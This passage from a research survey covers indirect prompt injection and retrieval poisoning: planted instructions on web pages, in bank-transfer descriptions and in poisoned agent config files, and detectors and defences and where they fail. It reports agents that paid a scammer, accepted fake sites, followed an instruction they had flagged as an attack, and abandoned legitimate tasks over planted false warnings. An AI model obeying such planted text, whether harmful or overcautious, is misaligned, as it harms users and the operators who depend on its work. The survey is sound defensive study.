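Adding up these rows would count some sites more than once, because the reports overlap. A page that asks for a $5,000 payment is in both Unit 42's and Sewani's lists, and a page selling running shoes is in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's. Both Unit 42 and Khodayari et al. include an instruction to print one word millions of times among their examples.

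The sources also use different criteria to classify pages. Unit 42 classifies a page by what would happen if a model obeyed it, so a joke about deleting a database counts as data destruction. Google also considers who probably wrote the page, and suspects that many such pages are pranks. Unit 42's 14.2% and Google's low opinion of the attackers could therefore describe much the same pages. Labels are even less consistent for text that keeps AI systems away. Google calls it deterrence, Khodayari and colleagues usually call it data protection, and Sewani calls one example a denial-of-service attack.

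### Pages built to deter or trap AI readers

Some site owners try to waste an AI visitor's resources. Google found an instruction that sends AI readers to a separate page that streams text forever. This is a slowdown attack, although its author seems to want to keep AI systems out rather than run up a particular company's bill. The surveys give no example of the subtler method in OverThink, which uses a decoy problem to make a model reason for longer. Searches for stock phrases would probably miss such a problem, because it need not contain any.

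Other pages contain instructions meant to identify AI visitors. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,499 instructions for a model to include a telltale phrase in its response, which can reveal that an AI system wrote a job application or forum post. Another 598 instructions, on only 18 hosts, are traps meant to make an AI visitor reveal itself through an action such as contacting a particular address. These instructions cause little harm to an ordinary user, but they could expose a job applicant who used AI to polish a letter.

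Andrews found two sites whose headers contained strings named after Anthropic's test triggers, which is the same idea as aphyr's refusal string. Another site used its error pages to warn off hacking agents.

Defenders are also developing text to stop AI systems that break into networks. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) describes prompts that lure attacking agents towards decoys and dead ends. In tests, they cut the attackers' success by up to 91% and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive. The prompts exploit the same weakness as a malicious slowdown attack. They have few legitimate readers to harm inside a private network, but on a public page they can affect any search assistant that fetches them.

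### Has any of it worked?

Finding an instruction on a page doesn't show that models will follow it. Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on 100 of the instructions found on real pages, giving each model the page in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for pages reduced to plain text, and 8% for small models given plain text. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 Mini, together followed the instruction in 5 of 800 runs.

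Plain text is probably riskier because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. The full server response had the lowest rate, 0.2%, but that figure is partly misleading because a quarter of those runs failed, mainly on pages that were too long for the model. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as an attack but still followed it.

Carefully designed attacks succeed more often. Andrews cites Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude for Chrome, a browser agent, in which attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without protections and 11.2% with them. The tests used a different task and different models, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it fits Google's view that people who plant text on websites mostly don't use the most effective known methods. In Andrews' own small test, three Claude models ignored planted headers by default, but when users asked them to do whatever the site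 directed, they complied seven times out of nine.

Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and tested it on the fake documentation, because summarising a page can't show whether an agent would spend money. Four of 26 models paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the DeBank test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the fake site under one set of conditions, but no model did when it could also see the real site.

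Zscaler describes these results as "measurable real-world impact", which overstates them. The tests used a sandbox with no real money, and the agent had no spending limit. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the scam asked for, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier attacks. Mascellino (2026), a news report also titled *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, says that the tests were sandboxed. But the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, says that the two campaigns caused financial losses. Nothing in Zscaler's report supports that, so anyone who counts incidents from the database would record a successful attack without evidence from the report.

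Unit 42 likewise knew of no confirmed case in which planted text had fooled a deployed ad checker. Later reports add signs of criminal interest but no victims. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four successful attacks on AI agents within ten days in July, but research teams carried out all four.

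The Cline incident is the closest thing to a confirmed success, if the account of the planted bug-report title is right. That instruction was on a public page, but it targeted one bot that had useful access. The victims of planted telephone numbers certainly lost money, but the reports of those scams describe false contact details, not instructions to a model.

Some successful attacks may have gone unnoticed. The companies that run assistants could check, because they can log which pages an agent fetched and what it did next. On a much smaller scale, a site owner can plant a harmless instruction and see whether agents follow it. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes pages containing instructions for visiting agents to contact a logging address and give their names. The address received 59 requests in 11 days. Eleven were the experimenter's own tests, so at most 48 came from agents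 that had obeyed. A request without a name counted as only partial confirmation.

### Mostly pranks, or mostly out of sight?

There are fairly strong reasons not to be alarmed by explicit instructions on public pages. Suppose an assistant fetched 100 million random pages a day. At the rate in the academic study, about 800 would contain a planted instruction. If the assistant followed 0.6% of these, as the closed models did, about five a day would work, and most of those would produce nonsense. The assistant would follow a command about once every three weeks, if it had a tool to run one.

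Only eight web pages in a million contain traps for AI agents, though Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with them.

Because assistants don't fetch pages at random, a handful of well-placed pages could matter more than thousands of jokes on obscure blogs. An attacker who gets a page to the top of the search results for one package name can reach most of the agents that look for that package. The attackers in the first campaign Zscaler reported were trying to do this.

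Site owners can also show different pages to different visitors. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the site had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. An attacker who can recognise a crawler can show it a harmless page and show the planted text only to a shopping agent.

Public archives also leave out the places where targeted attacks seem most likely. Common Crawl contains little social media, which Google is leaving for a separate study, and no private email or company documents. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, showed that the description of a €0.02 bank transfer could carry an instruction. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the bank's assistant would read the description and could deliver a phishing message. This was a security company's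 demonstration, and no web scan would have found it.

Code repositories are another gap. Coding agents automatically read AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for working on a project. Fadilpašić (2026) reports on hostile files of this kind in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. According to Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026), JFrog found 42 repositories seeded with them in late October. Harmful commands may therefore be more common in repositories than on web pages, perhaps because the agents that read repositories can usually run commands. The count of 42 doesn't show how many agents followed the instructions in these files.

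Most of the companies that warn about these attacks also sell protection. Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler promote their products in their reports, and Vissers and Van hamme's company sells security for AI agents. These companies therefore have a reason to choose alarming examples and to describe a page as an attack when it may be a joke. The pages still exist, and the academic study found many similar ones. Signals Corps had the same incentive and still reported that most of its cases were pranks, which makes that finding more believable. Google has a different interest, because it sells AI systems that people need to trust.

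Together, the surveys suggest that different people pursue each goal. Criminals who plant instructions on public pages mostly seem to want money, which they seek by promoting scam sites or obtaining payments. Instructions meant to make AI systems refuse or stall come largely from site owners who want to keep those systems away, and destructive commands look mostly like vandalism or jokes. These conclusions are much less reliable for poisoned content that contains no instructions. For example, a search for phrases addressed to AI systems would probably have missed nearly all the posts in the phone-number campaign.

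## How does the attacker's goal change detection and defence?

A defender can look for signs of poisoning in the corpus, the retrieved passages, the answer, the agent's actions and the usage bill. Checks on the corpus and the retrieved passages come early enough to stop any attack, but a poisoned passage may look ordinary. Later checks can look for the harm itself, but each attack goal needs a different check.

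### Traces of each goal

| Place | Malicious link | Harmful command | Refusal or soft failure | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | A web address that software can look up | A command or package name, which is also normal in technical documents | An instruction to refuse, or only a false warning | A decoy problem, sometimes tailored to its surroundings |
| Retrieved passages | The same address in results for unrelated questions | Code among ordinary prose | One passage that rules out an answer the others support | A passage that doesn't help answer the question |
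| Answer | An extra address | The command, if the assistant writes it out | A visible refusal; a soft failure looks like a normal reply | Usually none |
| Action | None, unless an agent opens the link | An unexpected tool call | An expected action that never happens | Repeated or unnecessary calls |
| Running costs | None | Usually none | Little or none | Far more tokens or time than usual |

An operator who tests only the accuracy of answers would miss malicious links and slowdown attacks, while one who watches only spending would miss nearly everything except slowdowns. Link checks, limits on tool calls, refusal monitoring and cost limits each deal mainly with one goal, so a company that relies on them needs all four. General detectors look for the planted passage itself, so in principle one detector could stop attacks with any of these goals.

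### Unnatural text and copied questions

Some planted passages read like gibberish because a program chose their words one at a time. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the *i*th token after reading the ones before it, the perplexity of a text with *n* tokens is

$$\left(\frac{1}{p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

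A perplexity of 16 means the model was about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

Shafran and colleagues compared about 680 of their content-only jamming documents with 250 genuine documents from Natural Questions. The genuine documents had an average perplexity of 16, and the jamming documents 291. A randomly chosen jamming document would have a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen genuine one about 95% of the time.

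That result is strong, but it applies only to gibberish. The filter would miss a fluent warning about an invented legal restriction, or a plain sentence recommending a website. The genuine documents were also encyclopedia prose. The false-alarm rate would probably be higher for a company's corpus, because it contains error logs, price lists and source code, to which a language model may also assign low probability.

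Many planted passages get retrieved because they repeat the user's question. Another filter, from Sung and colleagues, therefore rejects any passage that contains at least 95% of the question's terms, with rare words counting for more. It removed every planted passage that copied the whole question. Without an attack, the filter lowered ranking quality, where 1 is perfect, only from 0.465 to 0.440 on a collection of scientific claims, but halved it from 0.267 to 0.134 on a collection about nutrition and health. Questions in the health collection averaged only 2.5 usable terms, so a good document can easily contain all of them and be rejected.

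The filter was also much weaker when the planted passages contained only four of the question's terms. They still reached the top ten for 78% of questions in the first collection and 22% in the second. A stricter threshold removed most of them, but ranking quality without an attack fell below 0.1. Sung and colleagues also re-ranked the results for variety, but this did not change the share of affected questions.

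### Classifiers for embedded instructions

Other detectors look for text that contains instructions for the model. Some are classifiers that check each passage. TaskTracker, which Tran and colleagues survey, measures how the model's internal activity changes when it processes a passage, and flags changes that suggest the model has switched to another task. The same detector could catch an instruction to show a link, run a command or refuse to answer.

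Content-only jamming is hard to detect because it contains no instructions. Slowdown attacks are hard to detect for a similar reason, and three commercial guardrails flagged none of the OverThink text. In *OTora*, Li and colleagues argue that safeguards mainly look for harmful meaning or broken rules, but a model that reasons correctly for too long does nothing forbidden. They add that slowdown text can be relevant to the task, so a filter strict enough to remove it would also remove difficult but genuine documents.

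Classifiers also encounter documents that are supposed to contain instructions, such as setup guides. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that 34 of them can't support tasks in which an agent has to act on what it reads, for example by following a configuration file. These defences check the agent's behaviour only against the user's request. This limitation matters most when the attacker's goal is to have an agent run harmful commands, because coding agents routinely follow instructions in files.

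### Duplicates and influential words

An attacker who plants many passages may leave a pattern across them. Deleting exact duplicates did nothing against POISONCRAFT, because its passages all differed, but software can also look for passages that are very similar. *ShieldRAG* (2026) describes an existing defence that groups the retrieved passages by their embeddings and treats a tight group as suspicious. The defence then compares the wording within the group to avoid discarding a genuine passage along with the planted ones. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) presents another filter, RAGDefender, which lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 99% to 18% with ten planted passages for every genuine one.

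Broad goals may make poisoned passages easier to find. False answers differ from question to question, but in UniC-RAG's tests all 100 passages for a given goal carried the same instruction. A sentence that appears in 100 otherwise unrelated documents should stand out, although company documents also share footers and legal notices. Searching for repeated text fails against an attacker who plants only one document, as in most of the jamming tests.

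Detectors can also work backwards from the answer to the text that caused it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, present TRACE, which does this before the model has answered. For each token, with vector $x_i$, it computes

$$\mathrm{Influence}(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \rVert_2$$

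where *y* is a fixed opening for a reply, such as "The answer is". The influence is high if a small change to the token's vector would greatly change the chance that the model starts its reply that way. In the standard setting, TRACE treats a phrase as suspicious if it is among the most influential in at least four of the five retrieved passages, and then runs a second check on that phrase.

TRACE detected 88% of poisoned sets and raised false alarms on 13% of clean ones. It took about one second per question with two of the models and nine with a third. The false-alarm rate was 39% on 17 clean questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the same correct answer. Agreement among genuine sources looks much like coordination among planted ones, which is a problem because several other defences rely on agreement.

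Chen and colleagues tested TRACE only on PoisonedRAG, with five planted passages per question. A single jamming document could not meet the four-passage threshold. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an API can't use it.

Other tracing tools start from an answer that somebody already suspects. Tran and colleagues list several, including ContextCite, which finds the parts of the context that a statement depends on, and RAGForensics, which looks for the documents responsible for a bad answer. They describe such tools as still mostly diagnostic rather than preventive. Malicious links are the easiest to trace, because an operator can search the retrieved passages for the address. The operator can trace a refusal by removing passages one at a time. After a slowdown attack, the answer is normal, so the operator has to start from the usage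 records.

### Ten million passages, a hundred of them poisoned

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when poisoned passages are rare. For example, a detector might catch 95% of poisoned passages and wrongly flag 1% of genuine ones. In a corpus of 10 million passages, 100 of them poisoned, it would flag 95 poisoned passages and 99,999 genuine ones.

If *π* is the share of passages that are poisoned, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

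$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{95}{95 + 99{,}999} \approx 0.09\%$$

which is about one alarm in 1,050. A reviewer who spent a minute on each alarm would need roughly 42 working weeks to get through them. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine passage in 105,000.

Web scans have the same problem, because people who write about prompt injection quote examples of it. Google reported that security articles dominated the matches in its scan of Common Crawl. In the academic survey of the same archive, only 43% of the matches were planted instructions, even though the researchers searched for specific phrases.

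Running the detector on retrieved passages instead of the whole corpus helps. Attackers write poisoned passages to be retrieved, so these passages should make up a much larger share of the results than of the corpus. Suppose the invented company's assistant retrieves 50,000 passages a month, and a poisoned one accounts for 200 of those retrievals. The same detector would raise 190 correct alarms and 498 false ones, so 28% of alarms would be correct. However, the detector has to finish before the user gets an answer, and it misses poisoned passages that no one has retrieved yet.

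The attacker's goal affects how precise a check can be. An allowlist of a dozen websites produces few false alarms because the operator has defined exactly what is permitted. A check for misleading reasons to refuse has no such definition, and many genuine documents contain good reasons to refuse.

### Defences tested against jamming and UniC-RAG

Shafran and colleagues tested defences against jamming, and Geng and colleagues tested some of the same defences against UniC-RAG, mostly with the malicious-link goal. Each jamming document targets one question, whereas UniC-RAG's 100 passages together target 500 questions and share one goal.

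| Defence | Jamming | UniC-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | Held: success fell to 16% or less | Mostly failed: success fell by 6 to 20 points in three collections and not at all in HotpotQA |
| Fetch more passages | Helped partly | Failed: the attack mostly became more effective |
| Filter by perplexity | Held | Not tested |
| Train the model to ignore planted instructions (StruQ) | Failed against content-only documents | Not tested |
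| Train it to prefer the proper reply as well (SecAlign) | Held: success fell to 20% or less | Not tested |
| Have the model explain which passages are relevant (InstructRAG) | Not tested | Mostly failed: refusals still succeeded for 70% of questions |

Even when rewording questions works as a defence, it changes which questions the system can answer. It made the unpoisoned system stop answering between 5% and 14% of questions, depending on the model, and start answering a similar number of others. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo reworded a question about the Hindu festival of Holi by translating it into Hindi, and Llama-2-7B then explained the significance of Passover.

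Fetching more passages helped considerably against PoisonedRAG, which plants five texts per question. If the system fetches 50 passages, at least 45 are genuine or were planted for another question, and a false answer to another question does no harm. Fetching more passages also weakened the jamming attack, which uses a single document. When the system fetched ten passages instead of five, the attack's success rate fell from 66% to 51% on Llama-2-7B and from 39% to 26% on Vicuna-7B.

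Geng and colleagues tested UniC-RAG with the number of retrieved passages increased to 30, 40 and 50. In all four collections, the retriever returned planted passages for more questions as the number grew. On HotpotQA, the success rate fell slightly but stayed above 95%. These results differ from PoisonedRAG's because UniC-RAG pursues the same goal for every question. A malicious link works in the answer to any question, so a passage planted for one question is just as useful to the attacker when the retriever returns it for another. Developers who retrieved more passages because of the PoisonedRAG results may therefore have made malicious links and refusals more likely.

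The two training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, teach a model to treat retrieved text as data. Shafran and colleagues tested them with 20 questions, so each question is worth five percentage points. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, StruQ cut the success rate of documents with explicit instructions from 40–70% to 10–25%. Content-only documents succeeded more often with StruQ than without it in eight of nine tests. SecAlign also trains the model against giving the reply the attacker wants, and it worked against both kinds of document. However, its developers warn that the model may start ignoring legitimate instructions too.

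### Answering from each passage separately

A model that reads all the passages together can be misled by any one of them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question separately from each passage and software then combines the answers, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own answer. For some questions, RobustRAG provides a guarantee that holds whatever the planted passage contains, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

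The guarantee is easiest to see with multiple-choice questions, where each passage gets one vote. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the votes that genuine passages give to the leading answer and the runner-up, and let $k'$ be the number of planted passages. The attacker cannot change the result if

$$v_1 - v_2 > k'$$

If nine genuine passages split six to three, one planted passage can only make the split six to four, so the result is safe. If they split five to four, the planted passage can force a tie, so the result is not guaranteed.

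For short written answers, RobustRAG counts the keywords in the separate answers, keeps those that appear often enough, and has the model write a final reply from only these. With one planted passage among ten, it guaranteed a correct answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Without an attack, it was about as accurate as ordinary RAG in most tests. Actual attacks succeeded on at most 15% of short-answer questions, versus up to 97% without the defence. Replies took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

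Xiang and colleagues guarantee that the correct answer will appear in the response, which protects against some attacker goals better than others. The guarantee covers refusals, because a refusal doesn't contain the answer. The software also leaves out every "I don't know", so a passage that causes one isn't counted. The method should therefore defend well against a single jamming document, provided that enough other passages contain the answer.

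A correct answer with a malicious link added would still satisfy the guarantee. The keyword count would usually remove the link, since only one of the ten answers contains it. But a keyword needs fewer appearances to be kept when few passages yield an answer. In the tested settings, one appearance was enough if five or fewer passages yielded an answer, so a link could survive. The mathematics works with any scoring rule, so a developer could calculate a guarantee for links by counting any reply with an unapproved address as a failure.

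The method doesn't prevent slowdowns, because the model still reads the planted passage in a separate call and can spend thousands of tokens on it. It also isn't easy to apply to agents, because their next step often depends on the contents of one particular file.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer from each passage. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and software keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one with higher-ranked passages, because search engine developers have long experience of keeping spam out of the top results. The main guarantee is that the chance of a planted passage getting through shrinks quickly as the number of passages grows, provided that the attacker controls at most a fifth of them and the contradiction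 checker rarely makes mistakes.

Shen and colleagues also assume that a planted passage leads to an answer that contradicts the genuine ones. This is reasonable for a false fact or, in their example, for a product that wouldn't otherwise appear. It seems wrong for slowdown attacks and for POISONCRAFT, whose answers are meant to be correct apart from the extra link. Refusals are a borderline case because "I don't have enough information" doesn't clearly contradict "Howard Rollins", and a checker might label the two as unrelated.

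Related methods need a majority of genuine passages too. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes passages that look like outliers in a model's internal representations, and its guarantee assumes most passages are genuine. *PRA-RAG* (2026) limits how far planted text can shift the meaning of the combined passages, but it mainly addresses misleading content rather than planted instructions.

An honest majority is plausible for popular questions on the web, but less so for a company wiki where a single page has the answer. In PoisonedRAG, the five injected texts usually filled all five places in the results. The scam phone numbers are a harder case still, because Swiggy Instamart has no telephone support and every page that offered a number was therefore wrong.

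### When the defence does the refusing

Many defences decline to answer when they detect a possible attack. This is reasonable if the attacker wants the user to click a link or the agent to run a command, but if the attacker wants a refusal, declining to answer makes the attack succeed.

The effect of a detector on a jamming attack depends on how the system responds to an alarm. Suppose an attack places a planted passage in the results for 100 questions and, without a detector, blocks answers to 20 of them. A detector recognises 90 of the 100 passages. If the system refuses to answer whenever the detector raises an alarm, it refuses 90 questions and the attack blocks about 2 of the other 10. About 92 questions then go unanswered, more than four times as many as without the detector. If the system instead drops the suspicious passage and answers from the others, the attack blocks only about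 2.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* covers 41 defences. Of these, 8 examine the whole context and reject all of it if they find an attack, while only 6 can isolate a malicious segment or anything smaller. All 41 protect integrity and 17 also protect confidentiality, but none protects availability.

False alarms also cause refusals, even when there is no attacker. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per passage would raise an alarm on 4.9% of clean questions if it checked five passages for each. A system that refused at every TRACE alarm would refuse to answer about 13% of them.

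A defence can lower the attack's success rate by refusing to answer. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (Yingyan He, 2026) tested a system that answers questions about UK building standards, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. Without a defence, planted text produced the attacker's wrong value for 33 of 150 questions. One of the three defensive layers checked each answer against the evidence it cited. Every combination of layers that included this check brought the attack's success rate below the target, but the system refused 69–80% of the poisoned questions. The defence also suppressed good answers when there was no attack, and accuracy on clean questions fell by as much as 74 percentage points. In the main experiment, the checker never found a contradiction and only reported that it could not confirm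 the answer.

Another layer, which admitted text only from a registered list of documents, caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the same setup. It suits building regulations, where a few official bodies publish all the authoritative documents. But the list applied only to blocks of text, not to the graph of facts that the system also built from the documents. When He left a legitimate amendment off the list, its wording still reached the model through the graph in 14 of 16 cases, and poisoned text also got through this way.

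*PRA-RAG* sets a minimum accuracy and seeks the lowest attack success rate that still meets it, so a defence cannot simply refuse every query. When the attacker's goal is denial of service, researchers should also count refusals caused by the defence as successful attacks.

### False warnings and current models

Telling an agent to be careful can have the same effect. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tested agents on 51 legitimate tasks, with and without fake compliance warnings in the documents, notes and other untrusted text they read. The table gives the share of tasks that an agent completed without the warning but not with it.

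| Model | Original prompt | Prompt that puts caution first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the hardest model to fool with the original prompt and the easiest with the cautious one. With the cautious prompt, it still completed 96% of the tasks that had no warning, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. On the same kind of task, the cautious prompt lowered GPT-5.4's completion rate from 88% to 71%, which probably hides part of the effect on that model.

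Xiao then labelled each piece of text with how far the agent should trust it, and told the agent to check any warning against official records before stopping. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, Gemini's completion rate rose from 13% under the cautious prompt to 100%, DeepSeek's from 27% to 100%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73%. On 16 publishing tasks, GPT-5.4's rate rose only from 31% to 38%. Xiao supplied correct labels, but a deployed system would have to work out where each text came from and keep attackers from changing the labels. This is still probably the best available approach to false warnings, because the agent checks whether a warning is true rather than judging it by how serious it sounds.

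These three models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, but the experiment tests whether planted text can make an agent stop working, which most tests of prompt injection leave out. Xiao points out that the standard benchmarks, such as InjecAgent and AgentDojo, measure whether planted text makes an agent do something harmful. A model could score perfectly on them and still obey every planted instruction to stop.

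Other published rates for recent models also cover only some goals or mix them. The low rates for instructions taken from real web pages mostly concern requests for nonsense, and PIArena's rates combine four goals. A company choosing a model for an agent that can run commands would learn little about harmful commands from either test.

Some defences around the model work well against the most obvious harmful actions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* tested several with GPT-4o mini and found that Progent and Melon, which check an agent's tool calls, stopped nearly all attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool. Existing defences did much worse when the attack fitted into the task, for example by changing the account number in a payment the user had asked for.

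### Layers in a deployed system

Since each check misses attacks with some goals, developers usually combine several. Google described its defences for Gemini in June 2025. Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files, and Google adds text to the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. Before a reply appears, software uses Google's list of unsafe websites to remove suspicious links, and it blocks images from outside addresses. Gemini asks the user to confirm risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event, and tells the user when it has blocked something.

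These layers fit the first two goals well. A malicious link that gets past the classifiers still faces the link check, and a harmful action needs the user's approval. Google describes no comparable layer for refusals or slowdowns. A passage that makes Gemini decline a question would pass the link check and the confirmation step, because the reply contains no link and triggers no action.

Layered defences are also harder to evaluate than they look. If one layer stops 80% of attacks and another stops 70%, together they would stop 94% if they failed independently. But a content-only passage that gets past one instruction classifier will probably get past the next one too. One study tested all eight combinations of three defensive layers and found that the layers interacted so strongly that no layer's separate contribution could be measured. False alarms also add up, so three layers that each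 block 2% of legitimate questions could together block nearly 6%.

Layers that only record and compare, such as counts of refusals by subject and alerts on token use, don't add to that 6% because they let the answer through and leave the decision to a person. They can therefore cover the two goals missing from Google's list with little drawback.
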